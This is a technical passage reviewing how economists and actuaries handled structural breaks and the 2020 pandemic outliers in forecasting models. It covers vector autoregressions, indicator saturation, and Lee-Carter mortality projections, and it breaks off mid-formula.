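Ignoring a small break may make a forecast more accurate, so evidence of a break isn't enough to justify modelling it. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) introduced a test of the hypothesis that the full sample and the post-break sample give equally accurate forecasts.

For a model with only a mean and a known break date, the two forecasts are equally accurate when

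$$\frac{d^2\,m\,(T-m)}{T\sigma^2}=1$$

This is the signal strength that determines the power of Chow's test. Here $d$ is the shift and $m$ is the number of observations after it. In the window example the signal strength is 1.19, so the post-break forecast is slightly better than the full-sample one (120 against 123.6). Because the hypothesis allows for a small break, the 5 percent critical value rises from 3.84 to 7.00.

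When the break date is unknown, the post-break forecast is less accurate, so a break has to be larger before modelling it improves the forecast. The square root of the signal must exceed about 3 for a break 15 percent of the way through the sample, 2 for one in the middle and 1.2 for one at 85 percent. The threshold is lower for late breaks partly because trimming makes the estimated date too early on average, so the post-break sample includes a few older observations, which reduce the variance.

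The test also accounts for current conditions. If a series' carry-over changes while the series is at its mean, the next forecast hardly changes, because there is no gap between the series and its mean to carry over. An ordinary breakpoint test can reject stability in this case even though the break barely affects the forecast.

Boot and Pick applied their test to 130 monthly US economic and financial series, forecasting one month ahead from 1970 to 2015. For each forecast they used the latest 120 months and looked for a break in the intercept of an autoregression. The table shows the share of 120-month windows, across all series, in which each test found a break.

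| Model | Quandt-Andrews test | Boot and Pick's test |
|---|---|---|
| One lag | 21.9% | 10.2% |
| Six lags | 11.4% | 3.7% |

So half to two-thirds of the apparent breaks were not worth modelling, though the share varied widely between series. With one lag, some labour market and consumption series had relevant breaks in up to 70 percent of their windows, while prices and stock market series had hardly any.

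Using the new test instead of the Quandt-Andrews test to decide when to drop old data reduced the mean squared forecast error by an average of 5.2 percent with one lag and 7.1 percent with six. These averages leave out windows in which no test found a break, where all the forecasts were the same.

The test still trims the first and last 15 percent of dates, which is 18 months at each end of a 120-month window, so a forecaster can't use it to decide whether to model a break that began last month.

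### A dummy for every date

Indicator saturation, which Hendry and other econometricians developed from the late 1990s, searches every date, including the last. The analyst creates an impulse dummy for each observation and lets the data determine which to keep. A regression can't include them all at once, because 100 dummies would fit 100 observations perfectly and leave no residuals from which to estimate the noise. The analyst therefore adds them in blocks. The simplest version has three steps:

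1. Include dummies for the first half of the dates, and record those whose t-ratios exceed a strict threshold.
2. Remove them and do the same for the second half.
3. Put all the recorded dummies into one regression, and keep those that are still significant.

In practice, software usually tries several ways of dividing the dates into blocks.

A large shock late in the sample can inflate the noise estimate in a breakpoint test, which makes the shock harder to detect. Using blocks of impulse dummies avoids this problem. An impulse dummy has the same effect as deleting its date, so in the second step only the first half of the sample determines the mean and the noise, and even a huge shock on the last date can't inflate the noise estimate.

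Searching so many dates requires a strict significance level, because if nothing has changed, the expected number of false detections is roughly the number of dummies times that level. The table assumes 100 observations and a known noise level.

| Significance level | t-ratio needed | Expected false detections | Chance of detecting a shock of three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 | 5 | 85% |
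| 1% | 2.58 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 3.29 | 0.1 | 39% |

One false detection in the middle of a long series does little harm, since it removes only one observation out of, say, 100. A false detection at the forecast origin can matter more, because the forecaster may treat the latest figure as an outlier and ignore it.

Impulse dummies are poor at detecting a lasting shift because each one has to be significant on its own. Suppose the mean shifts by two standard deviations for the last five of 100 observations. At the 1 percent level, each impulse dummy has about a 28 percent chance of being significant. A single step dummy, equal to one on all five dates, has about a 96 percent chance if the regression contains no other dummies. Analysts can therefore saturate the model with step dummies instead, one starting at each date.

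In a model with only a mean, the coefficient on a step dummy is the average gap between the old mean and the observations since the step. Extending the dummy into the forecast period adds that average gap to the forecasts, as an intercept correction does.

On the last date, the impulse and step dummies are identical, so saturation doesn't help the analyst choose between an outlier and a level shift there. Castle and colleagues' 2026 procedure normally waits for a second large error before choosing a shape.

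## Economic forecasting models and the pandemic months, from 2020

Between March and April 2020, US payroll employment fell by about 15 percent, nearly 16 times the largest monthly fall recorded until then (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility*). Real income rose by about 12 percent in the same month, three times the previous record, because the government sent out emergency payments. The date and cause were clear without a statistical test, but economists who forecast with statistical models had to decide how much to learn from a few months unlike any others in their data, and how uncertain to be about the months ahead.

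### How a few months distort a VAR

Many of them used a vector autoregression (VAR), which explains each of several series by past values of all of them:

$$y_t = c + B_1y_{t-1}+\dots+B_py_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the list of this month's values, $c$ is a list of constants, each $B_i$ is a table of coefficients, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a list of errors with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. To forecast, the economist enters the latest values, computes next month's, and feeds those back in to compute later months. The coefficients determine the central path, or point forecast, and the spread of outcomes around it depends heavily on $\Sigma$.

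Carriero and colleagues' model has 16 US series and 12 lags, so each equation has 193 coefficients and the whole system has more than 3,000. To keep so many coefficients from fitting noise, economists usually estimate a Bayesian VAR, which combines the data with a prior belief about the coefficients. The standard choice, the Minnesota prior, pulls each series towards a random walk.

An extreme month enters the estimation first as an outcome and then, for the next $p$ months, as a regressor. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, an earlier draft of the same paper, use a single series with one lag to show how much one month can matter. Suppose a long history gives a carry-over of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.05, and ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1. Adding a month with regressor $x$ and outcome $y$, both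 measured from the mean, changes the estimate to

$$\hat\phi=\frac{400\times 0.70+xy}{400+x^2}$$

where 400 is $1/0.05^2$, the weight of the history. The table follows a series that stands 3 below its mean in March, 70 below in April and 14 below in May.

| Data used | Regressor | Outcome | Estimated carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| History to March | | | 0.70 |
| April added | −3 | −70 | 1.20 |
| May added | −70 | −14 | 0.28 |

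Adding April 2020 to the sample pushes the estimated autoregressive coefficient above 1, so the forecasts diverge. When May is added, its regressor, the April value, is so large that the May observation has about twelve times the weight of all earlier observations combined, and the estimate swings to the other extreme. In a VAR with 13 lags, April 2020 remains a regressor through May 2021.

### How much weight to give the extreme months

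Most of the treatments that economists proposed are versions of one equation, which Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, wrote down a few months into the pandemic:

$$y_t = c + B_1y_{t-1}+\dots+B_py_{t-p}+s_t\varepsilon_t$$

The number $s_t$ multiplies the standard deviation of every error in month $t$, and equals 1 in ordinary times. Dividing month $t$'s equations by $s_t$ gives an ordinary VAR in which that month counts $1/s_t^2$ as much as a normal month. Setting $s_t$ to 1 throughout treats the pandemic months like any others, while making it infinite in those months deletes their equations. In the example above, setting $s_t$ to 70 for April and 35 for May, roughly the sizes of the errors in those months, would keep the estimated carry-over at 0.695.

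Lenza and Primiceri estimate separate scales for March, April and May 2020 and assume that the excess then fades at a fixed rate, so that $k$ months after May

$$s_{\text{May}+k}=1+(s_{\text{May}}-1)\rho^k$$

They fitted the model to monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. The estimated scales for March, April and May 2020 were about 17, 70 and 20, so April received about one five-thousandth of the weight of a normal month. The estimated response of the economy to a surprise in unemployment was almost the same as if they had dropped the three months. When they treated the months as ordinary data, the responses exploded. They acknowledge that using one scale for all variables is only an approximation, since employment moved far more than prices.

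Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, recommend leaving out the data for March to June 2020 and keeping the later months. They argue that this makes sense if the pandemic was a huge shock to an economy that otherwise worked as before. If it changed how the economy works, the new observations should stay in and the old ones should perhaps count for less. How much weight forecasters should give each observation therefore depends on whether the pandemic was a one-off shock or a structural break, and in 2020 they could not tell which from the data.

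Dummies are another way to reduce the weight. Cascaldi-Garcia (2022), in *Pandemic Priors*, adds one for each unusual month:

$$y_t = c + \sum_i d_i\,1_{t=i} + B_1y_{t-1}+\dots+B_py_{t-p}+u_t$$

Here $1_{t=i}$ is the impulse dummy for month $i$, and $d_i$ is that month's shift in each series. Without a prior, each dummy would simply delete its month's equation. A parameter $\phi$ determines how freely the dummies can move. Suppose each $d_i$ has its own prior, centred on zero, with a standard deviation $1/\phi$ times that of the ordinary errors. The dummy then absorbs a fraction $1/(1+\phi^2)$ of the month's error, and the other coefficients come out exactly as they would with a known scale of

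$$s_t=\sqrt{1+1/\phi^2}$$

Lowering $\phi$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the share of the error that the dummy absorbs from half to 99 percent, and raises the scale from 1.4 to about 10. Cascaldi-Garcia sets $\phi$ close to zero, so in practice the method deletes the equations for the chosen months, March to August 2020.

Those six months are about 1 percent of his US sample, which has eight series and runs from January 1975 to March 2022. Adding the dummies noticeably changed the coefficients for consumption, industrial production, employment and unemployment, but hardly changed those for share prices or consumer prices. He also simulated four-variable systems hit by shocks of 5 to 20 standard deviations. The range of estimates included the true coefficients when he used the dummies, but sometimes did not when he left them out.

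Deletion, scaling and dummies all require the forecaster to name the unusual months. Bobeica and Hartwig (2021), in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for time series models*, avoid this by replacing the normal distribution of the errors with Student's t distribution, whose fatter tails make very large errors less surprising. This is equivalent to drawing a new $s_t$ at random every period. With $\nu$ degrees of freedom (fewer means fatter tails), an error of $z$ standard units in a single series gets a weight of

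$$\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}$$

If $\nu$ is 5, an error of 1 has full weight, an error of 3 has a weight of 0.43 and an error of 70 has a weight of about 0.001. As $\nu$ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the model becomes an ordinary VAR.

In a VAR with a shared scale, $z^2$ measures how unusual all the errors are together, so a collapse in GDP also reduces the quarter's weight in the inflation equation. Bobeica and Hartwig estimated Phillips curves for the euro area, single equations linking inflation to the strength of the economy. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 cut the estimated slope by 40 to 50 percent, though the changes were not statistically significant. Assuming fat-tailed errors did not solve the problem. Inflation had been fairly calm, so the equation's errors were small and those quarters kept most of their weight. In a VAR that included GDP, the same assumption made the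 coefficients much more stable.

Carriero and colleagues start from stochastic volatility, which many forecasters already used before the pandemic. In this model the variance $\lambda_{jt}$ of series $j$ changes gradually, with its logarithm following a random walk. They add two multipliers to allow for brief spikes. Leaving out the correlation between series, the error is

$$u_{jt}=\sqrt{\lambda_{jt}}\;o_{jt}\;q_{jt}\;\varepsilon_{jt}$$

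The outlier state $o_{jt}$ is usually 1, but with a small probability it jumps to a value between 2 and 20 for one month. The multiplier $q_{jt}$ produces fat tails, with smaller and more frequent surprises. Fixing $q_{jt}$ at 1 leaves only the large outliers, and fixing both multipliers at 1 gives ordinary stochastic volatility. If $\lambda_{jt}$ is also held constant, the model becomes the ordinary VAR.

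The treatments can imply almost the same coefficients and still make very different assumptions about the size of future errors.

| Treatment | Scale of errors in the extreme months | Scale after the forecast origin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAR | 1 | 1 |
| Deleted equations | Infinite | 1 |
| Dummies with a prior | $\sqrt{1+1/\phi^2}$ | 1 |
| Lenza and Primiceri | Estimated | Fades towards 1 |
| Student's t errors | Random each period | Random each period |
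| Stochastic volatility | Follows a random walk | Stays near its latest level |
| Stochastic volatility with outlier states | Persistent level times a brief spike | Persistent level, with occasional new spikes |

Carriero and colleagues also tried a version in which all 16 series share one outlier state. It detected outliers only from March to June 2020, the months that Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving out. It detected virtually none before the pandemic, whereas the version with separate states detected many in individual series such as real income.

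### The extreme values as regressors and starting points

April 2020 is still a regressor for later months even if the forecaster gives it almost no weight as an outcome, and a forecast made at the end of April starts from it. If 0.9 of a month's deviation from the mean carries over to the next month, and the series is 70 below its mean in April, the forecast for May is 63 below, however carefully the forecaster estimated the 0.9.

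Schorfheide and Song treated the values for March to June 2020 as missing during estimation, which also removed them as regressors. Their real-time forecasts still started from the actual latest values. Carriero and colleagues tested a version that treats outliers as missing both in estimation and at the forecast origin, and fills the gaps with the model's own estimates. It classifies a value as an outlier if its distance from the median is more than five times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data).

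This rule flagged payroll growth in each month from March to June 2020. It never flagged the unemployment rate, even though unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April alone, because moderately high rates had been common enough in the past.

Replacing the starting values changed the forecasts a lot. With data to April 2020, the missing-data version predicted that payroll growth would turn positive in the fourth quarter and then run at about 4 percent a year. The version with outlier states and fat tails kept the April figure and predicted a slump lasting until mid-2021. Both were too pessimistic, because employment started to recover in May, but the missing-data version was closer.

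### Point forecasts

Schorfheide and Song published their forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so hindsight could not influence them. Their VAR combines eight monthly and three quarterly US series going back to 1964. For these forecasts, they estimated it only on data up to January 2020. They compared the results with the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose respondents can use judgment and news that a model does not include.

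The model did badly at first. At the end of April 2020 it predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8 percent in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2 percent. GDP actually fell by 9.4 percent, and unemployment averaged 13.1 percent. The professionals' median forecast for GDP was more pessimistic than the model's and much closer to the outcome.

A month later, with the April figures added, the model's forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. Past shocks to these series had lasted a long time, so the model predicted that GDP would stay 15 to 20 percent below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13 percent. It treated the lockdown as a very large innovational outlier. Including the pandemic months in the estimation made the forecast worse, and the median forecast put GDP more than 40 percent below its December 2019 level by late 2020.

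From July 2020 the same model, with the same old coefficients, forecast about as well as the professionals, and often better for GDP. The extreme starting values had passed, and slow recoveries like those in the historical data were now a reasonable guide. (It did miss the rise in inflation in 2021, as did the professionals.)

Carriero and colleagues' results for spring 2020 show how wrong an ordinary VAR can be. With data to April, it predicted payroll growth of −136 percent for May, at an annualized logarithmic rate, which can fall below −100. Adding stochastic volatility to the model changed the forecast to −17.8 percent, and adding outlier states and fat tails as well changed it to −20.1 percent. These extra terms made little difference to the central path because stochastic volatility had already stopped the extreme months from distorting the coefficients.

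The differences between treatments of the pandemic months later shrank in some models. Schorfheide and Song compared forecasts from January and July 2021 using the full sample, only the data up to January 2020, and the full sample without March to June 2020. The median forecasts were very similar. But in Cascaldi-Garcia's model, the treatment still mattered in March 2022. The ordinary VAR predicted that unemployment would start rising almost immediately, while the version with dummies predicted about eight months of further decline.

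In a 2021 draft, Carriero and colleagues measured forecast accuracy from March 2020 to February 2021. Treating outliers as missing reduced one-month-ahead errors by up to 50 percent for the five-year Treasury yield and about 40 percent for hourly earnings and consumer prices, compared with using stochastic volatility alone. The comparison covers only twelve forecasts per series, and for some series, including hourly earnings, most of the gain came from avoiding a few very large errors early in the pandemic.

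Information from outside the model may help more than any of these changes to the errors. Bobeica and Hartwig found that an ordinary VAR gave stable inflation forecasts if they fixed the future paths of other variables at official projections, and that the forecasts became more stable as they fixed more paths. With a survey of professional forecasters, they needed only to adjust the forecasts to match expected inflation five years ahead. The published version, *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for inflation modelling* (Bobeica and Hartwig, 2023), reports that fat-tailed errors improved forecasts made without such information, but that the sizeable gains came from adding it.

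### The spread of outcomes

Deleting the extreme months, like giving each of them a dummy, keeps the estimate of $\Sigma$ as small as it was before 2020. Treating them as ordinary data inflates the estimate. In a sample of about 370 months, errors of 17, 70 and 20 standard deviations would roughly quadruple the estimated standard deviation permanently if the coefficients did not change to fit them.

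Lenza and Primiceri accept deleting the pandemic months when estimating coefficients but not when forecasting, because, as they write in their 2020 abstract, ignoring the recent data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". They predicted consumption, employment and prices on the assumption that unemployment would follow a consensus forecast, reaching 9 percent at the end of 2020 and 7 percent a year later. When they used data only to February 2020, the predicted range for consumption was narrow. Their own model gave a much wider range and a faster rebound.

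The data ended in May 2020, so they could not show how quickly the turbulence would fade. Lenza and Primiceri's prior assumed that the scale's excess over 1 would shrink by about 20 percent a month. Starting from 20 in May, the scale would be about 16 in June, 5 in December and 2.3 the following May. The wider ranges after May therefore came from a reasonable assumption, and Lenza and Primiceri could not compare them with outcomes. In the abstract of the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they write more cautiously that ignoring the data "may underestimate uncertainty".

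Schorfheide and Song tried the scaling method in their own model with data from 2021. The point forecasts were similar to those from deletion, and the January GDP forecast was slightly more accurate. But the prediction intervals were much wider than with any other treatment, and they judged the GDP interval unreasonably wide because the estimated scale faded too slowly.

Their evidence for the narrower intervals is also limited. They had only seventeen forecast dates from one episode and inspected graphs instead of counting how often the intervals contained the outcome. Some of their intervals missed the outcome. Unemployment fell faster than the 90 percent interval from July 2020 allowed, and consumption in the second quarter of 2021 was outside the interval from the previous December.

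Ordinary stochastic volatility models have a drawback, because they treat every increase in volatility as lasting. In Carriero and colleagues' model, the estimated volatility of payroll growth rose from below 10 before the pandemic to nearly 60 in April 2020, and the model's forecasts kept it there. Adding outlier states and fat tails raised estimated total volatility to about 90, but the persistent part peaked at only about 12. The model treated the rest as a spike that would not carry over to later months.

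Treating outliers as missing gave even narrower intervals. In June 2020, the 68 percent interval for annualized payroll growth in late 2021 ran from −16 to 19 percent with this method and from about −25 to 33 percent with outlier states and fat tails. The 2021 draft also tested a stochastic volatility model with a dummy for every month from March 2020. That model's point forecasts nearly matched those from the outlier model, but its intervals stayed as narrow as before the pandemic.

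Carriero and colleagues judged the whole predicted distribution by its log score, the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The table shows total scores for one-month-ahead forecasts, relative to stochastic volatility alone (higher is better).

| Model | March 2020 to February 2021 | July 2020 to February 2021 only |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier states | 232.6 | −1.4 |
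| Outlier states and fat tails | 225.3 | 3.2 |
| Outliers treated as missing | −739.5 | −66.2 |
| Ordinary VAR | −8,167.4 | −617.9 |

Almost all of the outlier models' advantage comes from March through June 2020, as does about 90 percent of the missing-data version's deficit. If the forecast distribution is normal, an outcome $z$ standard deviations from the forecast lowers the score by about $z^2/2$ points, so a single miss of 30 standard deviations lowers it by 450.

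The 2021 draft ranked the models differently because it used the continuous ranked probability score, which penalizes extreme misses far less. By that measure, the missing-data version had the best predicted distributions over the same twelve months. The results are compatible because that version usually predicted well but gave almost no probability to another outlier, and several more occurred.

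Evidence from calmer times is more useful for choosing a permanent method, since it covers many more forecasts. From 1975 to 2017, adding outlier states and fat tails to stochastic volatility hardly changed the accuracy of point forecasts, but it improved the predicted distributions two years ahead for most series, by as much as 15 percent for real income, which has frequent outliers. The additions made forecasts slightly worse in quiet periods, and from 1985 to 2007 stochastic volatility alone had the best log score.

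### Borrowing the errors of 2008

According to Schorfheide and Song, Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic's 2020 paper *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery* adjusted forecasts for the pandemic using experience from the 2008 financial crisis. One version estimates the model only on observations from around that crisis. The other is an intercept correction that uses the errors the model made then.

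An ordinary intercept correction carries the latest forecast error forward, so in spring 2020 it would have projected the lockdown's effect into every later month. Forecasters can instead use the sequence of errors from the 2008 crisis, which covers both the downturn and the recovery. For example, if a model predicts growth of 1 percent next quarter and its forecast was 2 points too high at the same stage of the 2008 crisis, the corrected forecast is −1 percent.

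The method takes the duration of the current shock from the earlier episode, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate it. The main risk is that the two shocks may unfold differently. The 2008 crisis began in the financial system and led to a slow recovery, whereas much of the fall in spring 2020 came from governments closing businesses that could later reopen. With only one earlier crisis to draw on, the forecaster can't tell which forecast errors from that crisis are typical of deep recessions and which were peculiar to 2008.

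### Revisions to the treatments, 2025 and 2026

More recent work applies these ideas to factor models, which summarize a large number of series by a few common movements. Hong (2025), in *Nowcasting Economic Activity with Fat tails and Outliers*, allowed for outliers in models that estimate current economic activity before official figures appear. These models were 44 percent more accurate than the benchmark during major crises. Modeling outliers as occasional large jumps, like Carriero and colleagues' outlier states, proved more robust than using Student's t errors because it captured the extremes without disturbing the estimate of slowly changing volatility.

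Another option is to transform the data so that outliers matter less. Hamilton, Ma and Xi do this in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2022, revised August 2026) by extracting common factors from two-year-ahead forecast errors instead of monthly changes. For a random walk, such an error is the sum of 24 monthly shocks, so one extreme month is a smaller part of it. In their example, one monthly shock in ten comes from a distribution with five times the usual standard deviation. The chance of an error of more than four standard deviations is 1.4 percent one month ahead and 0.005 percent two years ahead.

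They found this method very helpful with US data for 2020, but it dilutes a shock without removing it. The sum of 24 ordinary shocks, if they are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of about 4.9. A single shock of 70 would therefore still be about 14 standard deviations unless later movements offset it.

Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2025), in *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap*, combine a temporary shift in levels with a change in volatility. The output gap is the percentage difference between GDP and the level the economy can sustain. Their model uses 118 quarterly series from 2001 to 2024:

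$$y_{it}=D_{it}+\lambda_i'f_t+\gamma_i g_t+\xi_{it},\qquad f_t=A_1f_{t-1}+A_2f_{t-2}+s_tu_t$$

Here $D_{it}$ is a slow trend or constant, $f_t$ contains four common factors and $\xi_{it}$ is specific to each series. The extra factor $g_t$ captures unusual movements that many series shared in 2020 and 2021, an idea they take from Stock and Watson's 2025 work on the recovery. The scale $s_t$ comes from Lenza and Primiceri. Barigozzi and colleagues estimate the model in three steps:

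1. Fit it to data up to the end of 2019.
2. Keep those coefficients, and estimate the pandemic factor and the volatility scales from the later data.
3. Subtract the pandemic factor from the data and re-estimate the model on the whole sample, allowing for the changed volatility.

In the second quarter of 2020, euro area GDP fell at an annual rate of 47 percent. In the model, the output gap accounts for 27.2 points of this and the pandemic factor for another 15. When Barigozzi and colleagues instead removed outliers from each series separately, they removed the economic shock along with the noise, so the pandemic factor almost disappeared and the output gap stayed flat.

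They also estimated the volatility scale in each quarter from the data, without assuming a fixed rate of decay. The scale jumped from 1 to about 3.5 at the start of the pandemic and stayed above 2 until the end of 2022. If the excess had faded by 20 percent a month, as in Lenza and Primiceri's original prior, the scale would have dropped below 2 within about six months. Repeated lockdowns in Europe until early 2022 may explain part of the difference. The energy price shock of 2022 may explain some of the rest, because the scale rises with unusually large errors whatever their cause.

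## Mortality projections and the pandemic years, 2020 to 2026

Actuaries who project death rates had even less data on the pandemic than economic forecasters did. Most of their models use annual data, so at the end of 2020 the pandemic was a single observation, the last in the series. Their projections also run for decades, because a pension fund needs to know how long today's workers will draw their pensions. Schnürch, Kleinow and colleagues argue in *The impact of mortality shocks on modelling and insurance valuation* that many users of mortality models, including life insurers, need to address the pandemic explicitly.

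### The last year counts twice

The standard model, which Lee and Carter published in 1992, describes the death rate $m_{x,t}$ at age $x$ in year $t$ by

$$\ln m_{x,t}=\alpha_x+\beta_x\kappa_t+e_{x,t}$$

Here $\alpha_x$ is the age profile (old people die at higher rates than young ones), $\kappa_t$ is a yearly index that falls as mortality improves, and $\beta_x$ is how strongly the death rate at each age responds to the index. The last term is noise. To project death rates, the actuary treats the index as a random walk with drift, so it changes each year by a constant amount $d$ plus an unpredictable error.

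The estimated drift is the average yearly change. Adding up the changes cancels every value of the index except the first and the last, so over $n$ yearly steps the drift and the projection $h$ years ahead are

$$\hat d=\frac{\kappa_T-\kappa_0}{n},\qquad \hat\kappa_{T+h}=\kappa_T+h\,\hat d$$

The last value therefore counts twice, as the starting point and as part of the drift. A shock that lifts it by $s$ raises the projection by $s(1+h/n)$.

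Suppose the index falls from 0 to −40 over 40 years. The drift is −1 and the 20-year projection is −60. If a pandemic lifts the last value to −37, the drift becomes −0.925 and the projection becomes −55.5. Of the 4.5-point increase, 3 points come from the higher starting point and 1.5 from the slower drift, whose effect grows with the horizon.

The model thus treats the pandemic as both a permanent loss and a sign that mortality will improve more slowly. If the same shock had struck ten years earlier and then disappeared, it would have had no effect on the drift.

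### Giving the pandemic year less weight

One response is to give 2020 little or no weight. The Continuous Mortality Investigation, which produces projections for British actuaries, gave it a weight of zero in the core version of its 2020 model. Robben, Antonio and Devriendt (2021), in *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 shock*, measured how much such choices matter for Belgium.

They used the Li-Lee model, which combines two Lee-Carter models:

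$$\ln \mu_{x,t}=\underbrace{A_x+B_xK_t}_{\text{European trend}}+\underbrace{\alpha_x+\beta_x\kappa_t}_{\text{Belgian deviation}}$$

Here $\mu_{x,t}$ is the Belgian death rate. The European index $K_t$ is a random walk with drift, while the Belgian index $\kappa_t$ follows a first-order autoregression, so Belgium's deviations from the European trend eventually stabilize. The data cover 13 countries from 1988 to 2020. Robben and colleagues had to estimate the deaths at each single age for 2020, the most important year in the data, because most countries had published only weekly deaths by age group.

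Their first method changes the weight given to 2020 when estimating how the indices move, but still starts the projection from the 2020 values. With full weight, the downward drift for men was 13 percent slower than with zero weight (−0.2011 against −0.2319). The Belgian index for women changed even more. Its carry-over from one year to the next rose from 0.887 to 0.994, so a deviation would take about 110 years to halve instead of about six.

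Their second method also changes the starting point, by setting the logarithms of the fitted 2020 death rates to a weighted average of the logarithms of the rates observed in 2019 and 2020. The table shows the resulting cohort life expectancies, which allow for projected changes in death rates over the rest of people's lives. For 65-year-olds, the figures are the years of life remaining.

| Treatment of 2020 | Newborn boys | Newborn girls | Men aged 65 | Women aged 65 |
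|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier projection, without 2020 | 89.91 | 91.54 | 20.38 | 23.14 |
| First method, full weight | 88.05 | 89.52 | 19.43 | 22.22 |
| First method, zero weight | 89.28 | 91.42 | 19.69 | 22.77 |
| Second method, 2020 rates only | 87.07 | 90.06 | 19.10 | 22.52 |
| Second method, 2019 rates only | 89.91 | 92.11 | 20.30 | 23.32 |

The choice of how to treat the pandemic years changes projected life expectancy for newborn boys by almost three years. Giving those years zero weight in the first method recovers about two-thirds of the boys' loss relative to the earlier projection, but only about a quarter of the loss for men aged 65. A newborn's life expectancy depends mostly on death rates many decades ahead, when the drift matters a great deal, while a 65-year-old's depends more on the next twenty years, when the starting point matters more.

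In the worked example, giving the shock zero weight only when estimating the drift restores the drift to −1, but the projection still starts from −37 and reaches −57 instead of −60, so the actuary has in effect assumed a level shift. Replacing the 2020 rates with those of 2019 removes the shock from the starting point but requires assuming that mortality did not improve in 2020. The newborn girls' figure of 92.11, which is above the earlier projection, also reflects the second method's changes to other parts of the model.

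The weight also affects the stated uncertainty. With the first method, the 99 percent range for newborn boys narrows from 5.6 years at full weight to 3.4 years at zero weight. As with an impulse dummy, the narrower range leaves out the risk of another such shock. Robben and colleagues describe the weight as subjective and suggest that later research could estimate it from the data.

### Why the shock needs its own age pattern

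Changing the weight does not help the Lee-Carter model capture the pandemic's age pattern. The sensitivities $\beta_x$ are the same in every year, so a jump in the index changes death rates in the same proportions across ages as ordinary progress does. In the long run, mortality has usually improved fastest at young ages, whereas COVID-19 mainly killed old people.

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.02 at age 25 and 0.01 at age 85, and a pandemic raises the death rate at 85 by 10 percent but leaves the rate at 25 unchanged. To match the rise at 85, the index must increase by about 9.5, which raises the fitted death rate at 25 by 21 percent. A smaller increase would improve the fit at 25 but worsen it at 85. Either way, the projection carries the error into future years.

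Robben and colleagues found that the model overestimated Belgian mortality at young ages in 2020 and underestimated it at old ages. This happened because the jump in the European index came from deaths at older ages but had its largest effect on the fitted rates of the young. Leaving out the young does not necessarily help. In *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (2021), a Lee-Carter model fitted poorly to a simulated shock that grew with age, even when the data included only people over 65.

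Actuaries can't simply take the age pattern from an earlier disaster either. Wars mainly kill younger people, and about half of the deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic were among people aged 20 to 40.

### A separate term for the pandemic

Van Berkum, Melenberg and Vellekoop (2022), in *Estimating the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic using granular mortality data*, kept the pandemic out of the ordinary indices. They estimated a Li-Lee model for five countries on annual data from 1970 to 2019 and projected it forward as a baseline. They then added a pandemic term, the product of a new age pattern and a new time index. They estimated this term from weekly deaths in 2020 and 2021, after allowing for the usual winter peak.

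This keeps the pandemic from affecting the drift, which is estimated only from data through 2019. The weekly figures also provide 105 observations of the pandemic's severity instead of two. In the Netherlands, the age effect was close to zero below 60. Above that age, it rose steadily for men, while for women it rose until about 70 and then levelled off. Great Britain was an exception, with a substantial effect at every age compared, from 40 up.

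However, more frequent data on the same two years cannot show how long the effect will last. The weekly index was close to zero at the end of 2021, but it had been low before and then risen again in a new wave. Van Berkum and colleagues therefore set out scenarios instead of estimating the persistence. The pandemic index $h$ years after 2021 is

$$X_{2021+h}=\eta^hX_{\text{start}}+(1-\eta^h)X_\infty$$

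where $X_\infty$ is its eventual level and $\eta$ sets how slowly it gets there. They chose $\eta=0.5$ purely for illustration. The table shows what this implies, as a fraction of the 2021 effect.

| Scenario | 2022 | 2024 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely incidental | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completely structural | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decreasing impact | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Growing impact | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
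| New normal | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Increased resilience | 0.38 | −0.09 | −0.25 |

The first scenario treats the pandemic like an additive outlier, the second like a level shift and the third like a transitory change. In the last one, mortality ends up below the baseline, for example because the survivors are healthier on average than the population was before.

Period life expectancy applies a single year's death rates to a whole life. For Dutch males, the gap in this measure between the best and worst scenarios grows to about one year around 2040, then stays there because every scenario returns to the improvement rates estimated before the pandemic. Van Berkum and colleagues did not think the data could show whether those rates should change, so none of their scenarios includes a trend break. A projection for the Royal Dutch Actuarial Association used parts of their approach.

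### Jumps that stay, vanish or fade

To estimate the persistence of a shock, an actuary needs a model of how shocks develop. Robben and Antonio (2023), in *Catastrophe risk in a stochastic multi-population mortality model*, trace several attempts. Lee and Carter gave the 1918 influenza its own intervention term, which kept it out of their projections. Later researchers argued that such disasters recur and should be part of the projected risk. In 2006 Cox and colleagues added random jumps with permanent effects, and in 2009 Chen and Cox proposed jumps that last one year. Both put the jumps into the yearly mortality index, so the jumps had the same age pattern as ordinary mortality changes. In 2015 Liu and Li gave the jumps a separate age pattern but kept the one-year duration.

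Robben and Antonio use a model that switches between calm periods and periods of shocks lasting one or more years. They estimate it on European data going back to 1850, and users can leave out the world wars if they don't want them to influence the projected risk.

Goes, Barigou and Leucht (2025), in *Bayesian mortality modelling with pandemics*, let the data determine how quickly a jump fades:

$$\ln m_{x,t}=\alpha_x+\beta_x\kappa_t+\beta_x^{(J)}J_t+e_{x,t},\qquad J_t=aJ_{t-1}+N_tY_t$$

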